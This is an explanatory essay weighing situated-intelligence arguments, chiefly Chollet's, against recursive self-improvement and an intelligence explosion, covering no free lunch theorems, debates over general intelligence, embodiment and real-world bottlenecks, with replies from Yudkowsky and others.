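# Situated-intelligence arguments against recursive self-improvement

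## What an intelligence explosion is, and the case against it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the ability of AI systems, caused by AI systems improving AI systems. In the underlying process, recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI does the work that produces better AI, which then does that work better. RSI might accelerate, hold steady or peter out, so a person can accept that it is happening and still deny that it will lead to an explosion. François Chollet, who created the neural-network software library Keras, made the best-known case against an explosion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The case rests on situated intelligence, the view that what a mind can do depends on its body, surroundings, tools and culture as well as on its internal workings. If that is right, improving the internal workings alone may not make a mind much more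 capable.

### Good's argument and the "seed AI"

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published the original argument in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) reproduces the key paragraph. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

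Much of this is true by definition, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't fix how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build, so an explosion does not "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", under which, within a certain class of systems, increasing a system's intelligence by some amount increases the intelligence of the systems it can design by the same amount. If each gain were instead half the one before, a first gain of 10 points would lead to gains of 5, then 2.5, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed 20 points, so there would be no explosion.

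Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for the system that would start the process. Good's machine starts far above human level, but a seed AI need only start slightly above it, as Yudkowsky agreed in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. It then becomes more intelligent by designing its own improvements. The Alignment Forum's entry on *recursive self improvement* adds that a seed AI gains intelligence mainly through self-improvement, and that this would be harder for neural networks, which nobody designed for that purpose.

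That last expectation matters because the leading systems today are neural networks. They can take over the work people do to make the next model, but they do not improve by editing their own source code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly treats RSI as a process that can involve a whole research operation of people, computers, automated tests and AI agents, without requiring any single program to rewrite itself. AI agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

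### Three claims that people run together

"AI is improving itself" can mean that AI helps to build AI, that this help compounds, or that it compounds too fast for people to keep up. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Few people dispute that AI helps develop AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. But better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips without anyone calling that an explosion.

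AI's help with AI research compounds only if each improvement adds to the capacity for making further improvements. A growing share of AI-written code doesn't establish this, because AI could write a lot of code without the next model being any better at research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. Nearly all of them study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system gets better against a fixed outside measure, such as a set of software tests, and then levels off. Very few study open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the process that improves it or the standard of success.

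Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate that exponential growth can be slow or fast. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago reached a *k* of 1.0006 in December 1942, and its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction could not grow without them. Had *k* been 1.0006 counting only the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to react.

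Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI in the same way. The result is a "fizzle" if returns on reinvested intelligence are below 1, a "combustion" if they are slightly above 1, and an "explosion" if they are far above 1 and arrive quickly. He says he intends no argument by analogy, but the point about delay also applies to AI. Chan and colleagues note that developers can use a software advance in research almost immediately, while a hardware advance first requires years of manufacturing and construction. This is why much of the current debate concerns a software-only explosion, driven by better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues roughly define an "explosion" as AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less.

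### How a modern model is made

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which are neural networks with billions or more of adjustable numbers called weights. Building one starts with pretraining. A training program feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and other data, has it repeatedly predict the next fragment, and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. This occupies thousands of chips, and a training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but is not yet a very useful assistant.

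In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. For coding and mathematics, they also use problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the kind of text that led to a correct answer more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent progress in those two subjects. The method provides much less feedback for training where no program can check the answers.

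Researchers run experiments before and between the big training runs. They think of a change, such as a different arrangement of the network or a new mix of data, try it on a small model, and judge from the result whether it will help a large one. Each trial uses computing power, and results from small models may not hold at full scale. After a big run, researchers evaluate the new model by testing what it can do, where it fails, and whether it is safe to release. They use the results to guide the next round.

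Full automation would cover writing the code, gathering the data, having the ideas, running and interpreting the experiments, and deciding what to try next. AI is furthest along with writing the code. Chen and colleagues identify setting research directions as the bottleneck that keeps people involved. It includes both checking whether an idea worked and "choosing what deserves evaluation at all". Better automatic tests could help with the checking, but not with the choosing.

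### The case against, in five premises

Nobody has published the opposing case in exactly the form below. Four of the premises come from Chollet's 2017 essay, and the premise about skill acquisition comes from his 2019 paper.

1. No intelligence is fully general. Every mind is suited to some range of problems and unsuited to others.
2. Learning depends on a body and an environment, so nobody can raise a mind's intelligence indefinitely by improving the mind alone.
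3. Most human ability lies in culture: in language, books, tools, institutions and other people.
4. Intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, and adding skills or computing power does not by itself raise that efficiency.
5. Self-improving systems meet bottlenecks, which hold their progress to a steady or slowing pace.

Therefore an intelligence explosion is implausible.

Chollet argues that generality has limits by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He adds that an octopus's intelligence is specialized in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. He illustrates the role of the body by imagining a new human brain in an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubts that it would survive a few days. He compares tuning the brain alone to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor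 belt. His example for culture is a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. He concludes that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".

The 2019 definition of intelligence measures how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. By this measure, a program that has mastered a thousand tasks after enormous practice may be less intelligent than a child who learns one of them in an afternoon. If that is the right measure, a system's test scores could rise while its intelligence stays the same.

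Chollet argues that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. His main example is science, which already improves itself by using its own results to make further progress. Yet by his estimate, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

The first four premises are objections to the step from a better machine to a much better designer of machines. The premise about bottlenecks could support the conclusion alone, because bottlenecks could prevent an explosion even if that step holds. The premise about generality could not, because a system that was hopeless at everything except AI research would be specialized in the way Chollet describes, and it is also the system that a software-only explosion requires. The middle premises matter only if an AI company cannot supply the relevant bodies, surroundings and culture.

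### Who relies on which premise

People who make these arguments rely on different premises. Chollet relies on all five. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, relies on the first two. He denies that human intelligence is general and holds that systems trained mostly on text lack the understanding of the physical world that animals get from their senses. Nathan Lambert, who works on the post-training of openly released language models, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but argues that bottlenecks create too much friction for the self-improvement loop to run away. Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, also argues from bottlenecks, specifically the physical limits of chips. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, combine bottlenecks with the premise about culture. They attribute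 people's power over their surroundings to accumulated knowledge and technology, and they expect real-world testing and adoption to set the pace for AI.

So an objection that sinks LeCun's position may leave Dettmers's untouched.

### Impossible, implausible, or slower than feared

Chollet calls an intelligence explosion impossible in his title, but in the text he concludes that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice", which is a weaker claim about what tends to happen. In a blog post on the essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of it but rejected the title. Barak thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make further progress, and he expects this to continue through better tools rather than simulated geniuses.

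The three verdicts need different support. To show that an explosion is impossible, a critic needs a law or theorem that rules out every route. To show that it is implausible, a critic needs evidence that the limits take effect early, not just that they exist. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky grants that any learner needs some experience of a new problem, but observes that this doesn't mean it needs a lot of experience, or decades rather than days. A critic who argues that an explosion would be slower than feared accepts that improvements compound and disputes only the speed. This verdict may be the easiest to defend, but it is less comforting than it sounds. For his slow case, "combustion", Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year, compared with about two decades at recent growth rates.

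### What machine learning researchers think of the argument

Katja Grace and colleagues asked large samples of machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely the explosion argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems did "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the 2023 results. The median of the 299 answers was 41–60%, as it had been in both earlier rounds.

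Researchers were less confident when asked about outcomes. These questions started from high-level machine intelligence, the stage at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after that. The median for explosive growth within the same two years was 20%, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. A person may find the argument broadly correct without expecting an intelligence explosion, or without expecting one so soon, because the argument is that progress "could" speed up.

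The 41–60% figure is conditional on AI already doing nearly all the research, so it is not the overall probability that an explosion will happen. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because of such assumptions, particularly the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will arrive. The answers are also three years old and predate the agents that now write most of the code at AI companies.

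Later evidence of researchers' views is narrower. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement is possible, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. They were drawn from 182 people invited, many of them found through papers and workshops on self-improvement or through personal contacts, so the sample probably leans towards people who already took the subject seriously. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond human understanding or control. The signatures don't show how many employees disagree, but they do show that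 the worry is common among people who do the work. In a newer survey of AI researchers, reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But a researcher could favour that policy out of concern about misuse or jobs while thinking Good's argument is a bad one.

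## Whether any intelligence is general

Chollet's first premise is that no intelligence is fully general. He wrote in the 2017 essay that a problem-solving method "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". On this view, people and octopuses do not have different amounts of a single quantity called general intelligence. That would be a problem for Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which seems to require such a quantity to grow rapidly.

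### The no free lunch theorem

The theorem Chollet cites concerns search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of options and a problem, *f*, that gives each option a value from a finite list. A search algorithm tries an option, learns its value, and uses everything it has found so far to choose an option it has not yet tried. Performance can be any measure that depends only on the values found, such as the best value after *m* trials. Now add up an algorithm's expected performance over every possible problem, counting each problem once. The total is the same for any two algorithms A and B:

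Σ E(performance | *f*, *m*, A) = Σ E(performance | *f*, *m*, B), where both sums run over all possible *f*.

Whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on the rest. If the goal is to find the highest point, an algorithm that always climbs does no better on average across all possible problems than one that always descends.

A parallel result covers learning from examples. Averaged over all the ways the data could be distributed, according to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), no method of sorting items into classes beats random guessing on items outside its training data. A small case shows why. Suppose three inputs each have a label, 0 or 1, which makes eight possible labellings. A learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. Whichever two labels it sees, exactly two labellings fit them, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1, so any guess is right in one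 case and wrong in the other. Every rule therefore scores four out of eight, including the rule "copy the last label you saw":

| Labelling | Guess for the third label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | right |
| 001 | 0 | wrong |
| 011 | 1 | right |
| 111 | 1 | right |
| 010 | 1 | wrong |
| 100 | 0 | right |
| 101 | 0 | wrong |
| 110 | 1 | wrong |

But suppose the labels record whether ice melts at three temperatures, in rising order. Ice that melts at one temperature also melts at any higher one, so only the first four labellings can occur. Copying the last label is now right for three of those four, and no other rule does better. The same rule is right for only one of the four labellings that cannot occur, so it is right for exactly half of all eight.

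This is the standard objection to Chollet. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". In the MIRI reply, where Aaronson's remark appears, Yudkowsky argues that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the future is unrelated to the past. People would fail in such worlds too, but nobody lives in one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems do not imply that all problems should be weighted equally. The equal weighting is a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms.

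Wolpert argues, however, that structure in the real world isn't enough to favour a particular algorithm, because the structure has to suit the algorithm. A world that produced only the last four labellings in the table would be just as structured, but copying the last label would work very badly there. Wolpert and Macready likewise say that a designer must know the structure and build it into the algorithm. The objection to Chollet therefore also needs the claim that some learners make assumptions that fit the real world across a very wide range of problems.

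The success of science is good evidence for that step. Researchers routinely test learning methods on data held back from training and keep the one that does best. Wolpert imagines a perverse scientist who keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, both do equally well, and nobody has managed to write down the assumption about the world that makes the normal practice better, yet it works. If the theorem showed that no machine could be usefully general, it would also show that a good track record is no reason to trust a method, which Chollet presumably doesn't believe.

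Later work narrowed the range of problems to which the theorem applies. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint start from the result that, for a set of equally likely search problems, all algorithms perform equally well on average only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the values among the options in any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. A set of smooth hills isn't closed in this way, because shuffling the heights gives jagged landscapes that are not in the set. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

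### Degrees of generality

If some assumptions fit the world better than others, one method can be more general than another without being good at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this in the MIRI reply with a series of increasingly general rules for predicting coin flips.

The bottom rung is a fixed guess that a coin has a 73% chance of landing heads. No rule can do better for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but for any other coin the guess is wrong and never improves.

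Laplace's rule of succession is one step more general. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is the correct estimate for someone who starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. It gives 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. With the 73% coin, its estimate will probably be around 3/4 within a dozen flips and close to 73% after a couple of hundred, so the specialist's initial advantage soon becomes very small. Laplace's rule also adjusts if the coin lands heads only 7% of the time.

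But Laplace's rule only counts how often each outcome has occurred. Given the repeating sequence heads, tails, tails, it settles on a one-in-three chance of heads and stays there, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts nearly every flip, so people are on a higher rung. Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the top. This method considers every sequence that a computer program could generate and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. After each flip, it drops the programs that predicted wrongly and uses the rest to predict the next one. It would eventually learn any pattern that a program much shorter than the data could produce. No real computer could run it, but it shows that the ladder continues above people.

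Using a more general prediction rule makes predictions only slightly worse, even when the extra generality is useless. On a fair coin, for example, Laplace's rule soon gives heads a probability near 50%, and from then on it does about as well as a rule fixed at 50% from the start.

Chollet could answer that every rung is still specialized, since even Solomonoff induction does slightly worse than blind guessing in a world that avoids patterns. That is true, but it makes "specialized" a much weaker objection. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of the essay, made this point with AIXI, an idealized agent that plans using Solomonoff induction. By Chollet's standard, AIXI would be specialized in the problem of being AIXI, and a runaway self-improving machine would be specialized in being a runaway self-improving machine.

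In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of this kind of generality. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave each agent π a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The no free lunch theorem doesn't make all agents tie on this measure, because the measure gives simpler environments more weight.

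*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) dismisses the definition as unfeasible because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. This seems a poor objection to a measure, since an agent can have a score without mastering every environment. A more serious problem is that nobody can calculate K in general, so nobody can work out a real system's score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the descriptions, and nothing in the mathematics singles out one language as correct.

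### Abilities that do not fit on one scale

A better version of Chollet's premise centres on arbitrary weights and needs no theorem. On Yudkowsky's ladder, each mind can do nearly everything the one below it can, and more. Real minds don't form such a ladder. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than either.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no single scale of intelligence. To rank two systems, one would have to list the kinds of task that matter, decide how much each counts, and combine the results. One reasonable set of choices might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, equally reasonable, might give it a very different score. Better testing wouldn't settle which was right, because the disagreement is over what to count. IQ scores don't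 solve this problem, because at best they track a wider set of abilities only in humans, and language models already beat the average person on such tests without matching people across the full range of tasks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks, worse than people at others, and prone to odd mistakes even where it excels. Their main example is image-recognition software, which can mislabel a picture after changes no person would notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. So a ridiculous error does not prove that a system is incompetent overall, nor does a dazzling result in one subject prove that it is competent in another.

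Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence has intelligence on its vertical axis, which requires a single ordering. Chalmers's proportionality thesis has the same difficulty, since it is stated in terms of raising a system's intelligence "by some amount". Good's version of the intelligence explosion mostly avoids the problem, because a machine that beat every person at every intellectual task would be ahead of people however one weighted the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely, because a system built so differently from a brain will probably keep some weak spots.

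Even then, one can describe an explosion without mentioning intelligence. Researchers can measure how much computing power it takes to reach a given score on a given test, and how fast that amount falls from year to year. If AI systems' own work made it fall faster and faster, progress would be accelerating, even without a common scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky argues more bluntly in the MIRI reply that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that critics who prefer not to call that a gap in intelligence can call it something else. He is right that the lack of a common scale doesn't make differences in power any smaller, but it does make them harder to forecast, since a lead in one ability may not bring a lead in the next.

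### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 two well-known AI researchers argued publicly over whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on a podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck" at it because people lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves as a computer does.

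Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it is learning, as the no free lunch theorem implies. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could in principle learn anything computable. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. As for chess, Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the 747.

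Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered at length in a February 2026 paper. They argue that what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real brains have little of either and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". The arithmetic supports them. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow about a million combinations, and the number of ways to label those combinations yes or no has more than 315,000 digits. But their reply repeats the no free lunch argument and has the same weakness, because nearly all of those labellings are patternless and being unable to learn them does no harm.

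Chess is better evidence, because it is an orderly problem that people care about. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is not actually good at chess. He is good for a human, but a programmer can fairly easily write software that plays far better. They conclude that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. Hassabis could accept all of this and still point out that people wrote the software.

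Much of the disagreement is over the word "general". Both men think that finite systems specialize, and Goldfeder and colleagues describe the human ability to adapt as "incredible" within the range for which people evolved. They consider even Chollet's 2019 wording, that human intelligence is "general" in a limited sense, a contradiction in terms. They propose replacing the goal of general intelligence with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to "exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to do useful tasks that people cannot.

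Humans can design AI systems, so LeCun's preferred goal would include a machine that could learn to design them better than any person. Good's argument starts from almost exactly that machine. If LeCun has a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, it cannot be that intelligence is specialized.

### How much generality AI research needs

Specialization may even support the case for recursive self-improvement. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited resources does best by concentrating them. Training one system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each, and they cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what a narrow focus can achieve. This suggests that a system built for AI research could outperform both human researchers and an all-purpose AI. Yudkowsky similarly notes in the MIRI reply that natural selection never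 adapted people to building AI, whereas a machine could be specialized for programming "in exactly the way that human brains aren't".

AI research is a much less well-defined problem than protein folding. AlphaFold had one task, predicting protein structures, and researchers could check its predictions against known structures. A research system has to do every part of the job, from writing code to deciding what is worth trying next, and it may have some of the necessary abilities without the others. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about strange intelligence, superb programming is weak evidence of good judgement about experiments.

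Developers also do not have to choose between one broad system and one narrow one. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. They note that some large models send each query to a specialized subset of their weights, so a model that looks general from outside may work as a collection of specialized parts. Developers could similarly combine separate systems for coding, analysis and planning.

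An explosion therefore requires breadth across the parts of AI research, which is far less than generality across all problems but much more than skill at writing code. How much breadth is enough depends partly on who does the work the system can't. If a system did everything well except choose experiments, people could choose them, and research might still go much faster than it does now. But research could not keep accelerating for long, because each round would have to wait for people to choose the experiments.

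## Bodies and environments as limits on learning

A system broad enough for AI research would still have to learn how to do it. Chollet's second premise is that learning depends on a body and an environment. Roboticists made a similar argument decades before his essay.

### Robots and softbots

In the 1980s most AI researchers gave a machine an internal description of the world, with a symbol for each object, and programmed it to reason over that description before acting. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, rejected this approach in his paper "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. The layers linked sensors to motors fairly directly, so the robot could react to what was in front of it without consulting a stored map.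 Brooks particularly disliked the assumption that a machine could hold knowledge "independent from the way or circumstances in which it was acquired", as *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes him. He later complained that critics had taken him to oppose all internal representation.

Brooks wanted mobile robots to be the foundation of AI research. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this. He argued that operating systems and databases are also real environments, and that experiments in them are cheaper. His group at the University of Washington was developing a "softbot", or software robot, for the UNIX operating system. It needed no wheels or cameras, but like a robot in a building, it had to plan with incomplete information and mix planning with acting.

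Today's coding agents work in much the same environment as the softbot. So even if learning requires an environment, it doesn't necessarily require a body.

### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet doubts that a human brain would survive in an octopus's body, because human brains are innately set up for hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He concludes that intelligence can expand only if the mind, the senses and limbs, and the environment develop together.

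Yudkowsky replies in the MIRI essay that built-in assumptions can be of two kinds, which he illustrates with the biased coin. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble a fixed guess of 73% heads, which no experience can change. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73% but adjusts with each flip. If the coin really lands heads 7% of the time, another 1,000 flips will bring this estimate down to about 13%, and 10,000 flips will bring it below 8%. Assumptions of this second kind slow learning but don't prevent it. Nobody has done the octopus experiment, so nobody knows which kind the brain has.

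Even the worse case might not matter much, because Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate practice, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. They could also train a neural network to control the arms for them. He considers this second option the closest parallel to a seed AI, which could build itself a new controller instead of relying on the one it started with.

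Yudkowsky also points out that people can function on the Moon, although no human brain evolved there. Chollet could answer that astronauts needed spacesuits and a space programme, and that this is what he means by an environment developing along with the mind. I think that answer is fair, but it also weakens his argument, because people designed the spacesuits. If a mind can improve its own environment, then doing so is one more task for the mind, and how much this slows progress depends on how long the task takes.

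### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun puts the problem in the data. Language models learn from tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three quarters of a word. A competitive model trains on about 30 trillion of them, or roughly 10^14 bytes, according to TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*. A person would need about 400,000 years to read that much. LeCun compares this with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the total is:

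16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

Four years of looking at things provide about as much raw data as nearly all the freely available text on the internet. From this, LeCun concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text" (quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*).

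LeCun's comparison of a child's visual data with a model's training text has changed a lot. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version in which each of the million fibres in an optic nerve carried 10 bytes a second and the largest models trained on 10 trillion tokens. On those figures, the child had seen 50 times more data than the model. LeCun has since cut the child's total by a factor of ten, while the amount of training text has grown several times over, and he now finds the two totals equal. He still draws the same conclusion as he did from the fiftyfold gap, so the ratio can't be what supports it.

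Bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can get out of data. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats what the child saw the second before, whereas people write text to tell each other things. LeCun argues that this repetition is an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to predict. That may be right, but it concerns the kind of data rather than the amount. Children born blind are a harder case for him, because they receive none of the 10^14 bytes of visual data and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence. They do touch things, move around and talk to people, which suggests that acting in the world may matter more than the volume of visual data.

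Visual data is easy to get. According to TeamDay's figures, people upload as much video to YouTube in 30 minutes as a child sees in four years. If video is what models are missing, an AI company can supply it without giving them bodies. LeCun evidently agrees, since he left Meta and founded the company AMI to train models on video and other sensory data.

### What a world model is

LeCun thinks that such models should learn a "world model", as he explained in a conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). A world model takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would result. A system with a good world model can plan by searching for a series of actions that the model predicts will lead to a goal state. This is how a person can work out how to get a heavy sofa up an unfamiliar staircase before lifting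 it.

The difficulty is choosing what to predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the network turns a scene into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details, and another part predicts the next description. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature without following individual molecules. Similarly, someone who sees a bottle drop knows that it may splash, but not where each droplet will land.

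Infants learn by acting as well as by watching. LeCun describes eight-month-olds who throw one toy after another from a highchair and watch each one fall. They are checking a prediction. A helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just learned. This seems to me a much better argument for the premise than the count of bytes. But an infant's experiment needs an action and a result, and a program can have both, since it can change a line of code, run it and check the result.

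LeCun also objects that a pure language model produces its answer token by token and never searches for a good one. He acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose between them, which he calls a very primitive form of search. Even so, his objection applies much less to those systems.

LeCun nonetheless says he has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs have to come first, and he expects AI to remain a tool for scientists for a long time. Whether his view rules out an intelligence explosion therefore depends on who finds the breakthroughs. If AI systems could find them, his argument would imply only a delay.

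### Feedback from the real world

Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on how a machine's makers find out whether it works than on what it can sense. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and then organizations, laws and habits change to suit them. Later stages depend on earlier ones, but Narayanan and Kapoor add that the earlier stages can advance only through feedback from the later ones, so progress in the lab has to wait for progress outside it. Their usual example is self-driving cars. Prospect reports that they also studied trials of hospital software for predicting conditions such as sepsis, and that the software often failed when real patients depended on it.

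They also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. An engineer who knows how to fix a power station but isn't allowed inside has capability but not power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they use this distinction to reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that extra capability would achieve very little in some areas. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. More calculation keeps improving play in chess, but the newsletter suggests that good forecasters with simple software probably already get nearly all the accuracy the available data allows.

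Narayanan and Kapoor write that the bottlenecks to "building and deploying" powerful AI lie outside the systems, so improving a system's technical design can't remove them. The point about deploying is fairly convincing, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which is a rise in ability. They themselves expect AI's effects on society to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. A company could in principle have an explosion of ability on its own computers and then spend decades persuading hospitals to use the results.

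Slow organizational adoption may not protect anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through that process, which is why they want society to build up its defences. A critical essay, *ai is not normal technology*, adds that effects that are gradual at first need not stay gradual.

So the argument depends on the part about building, which looks weakest in AI research. A company that makes a better tool for AI research can be the first to use it. It doesn't need to persuade a hospital or wait for a regulator, and its own researchers can report the same day if the tool doesn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote in the newsletter that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

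### From some experience to a lot of it

Chollet, LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor all start from the true premise that a learner needs experience of what it is learning. To conclude that progress will be slow, they also need the claim that the learner needs a great deal of experience or can only collect it slowly. Yudkowsky's main complaint in the MIRI essay is that Chollet never argues for this second claim. He compares Chollet's reasoning to saying that a supernova is harmless because its heat is finite, and asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

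His own evidence comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's first successful Go program, AlphaGo, initially learned from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned the game from scratch in three days by playing against itself. It became far better than any person, surpassing knowledge that people had built up over many centuries.

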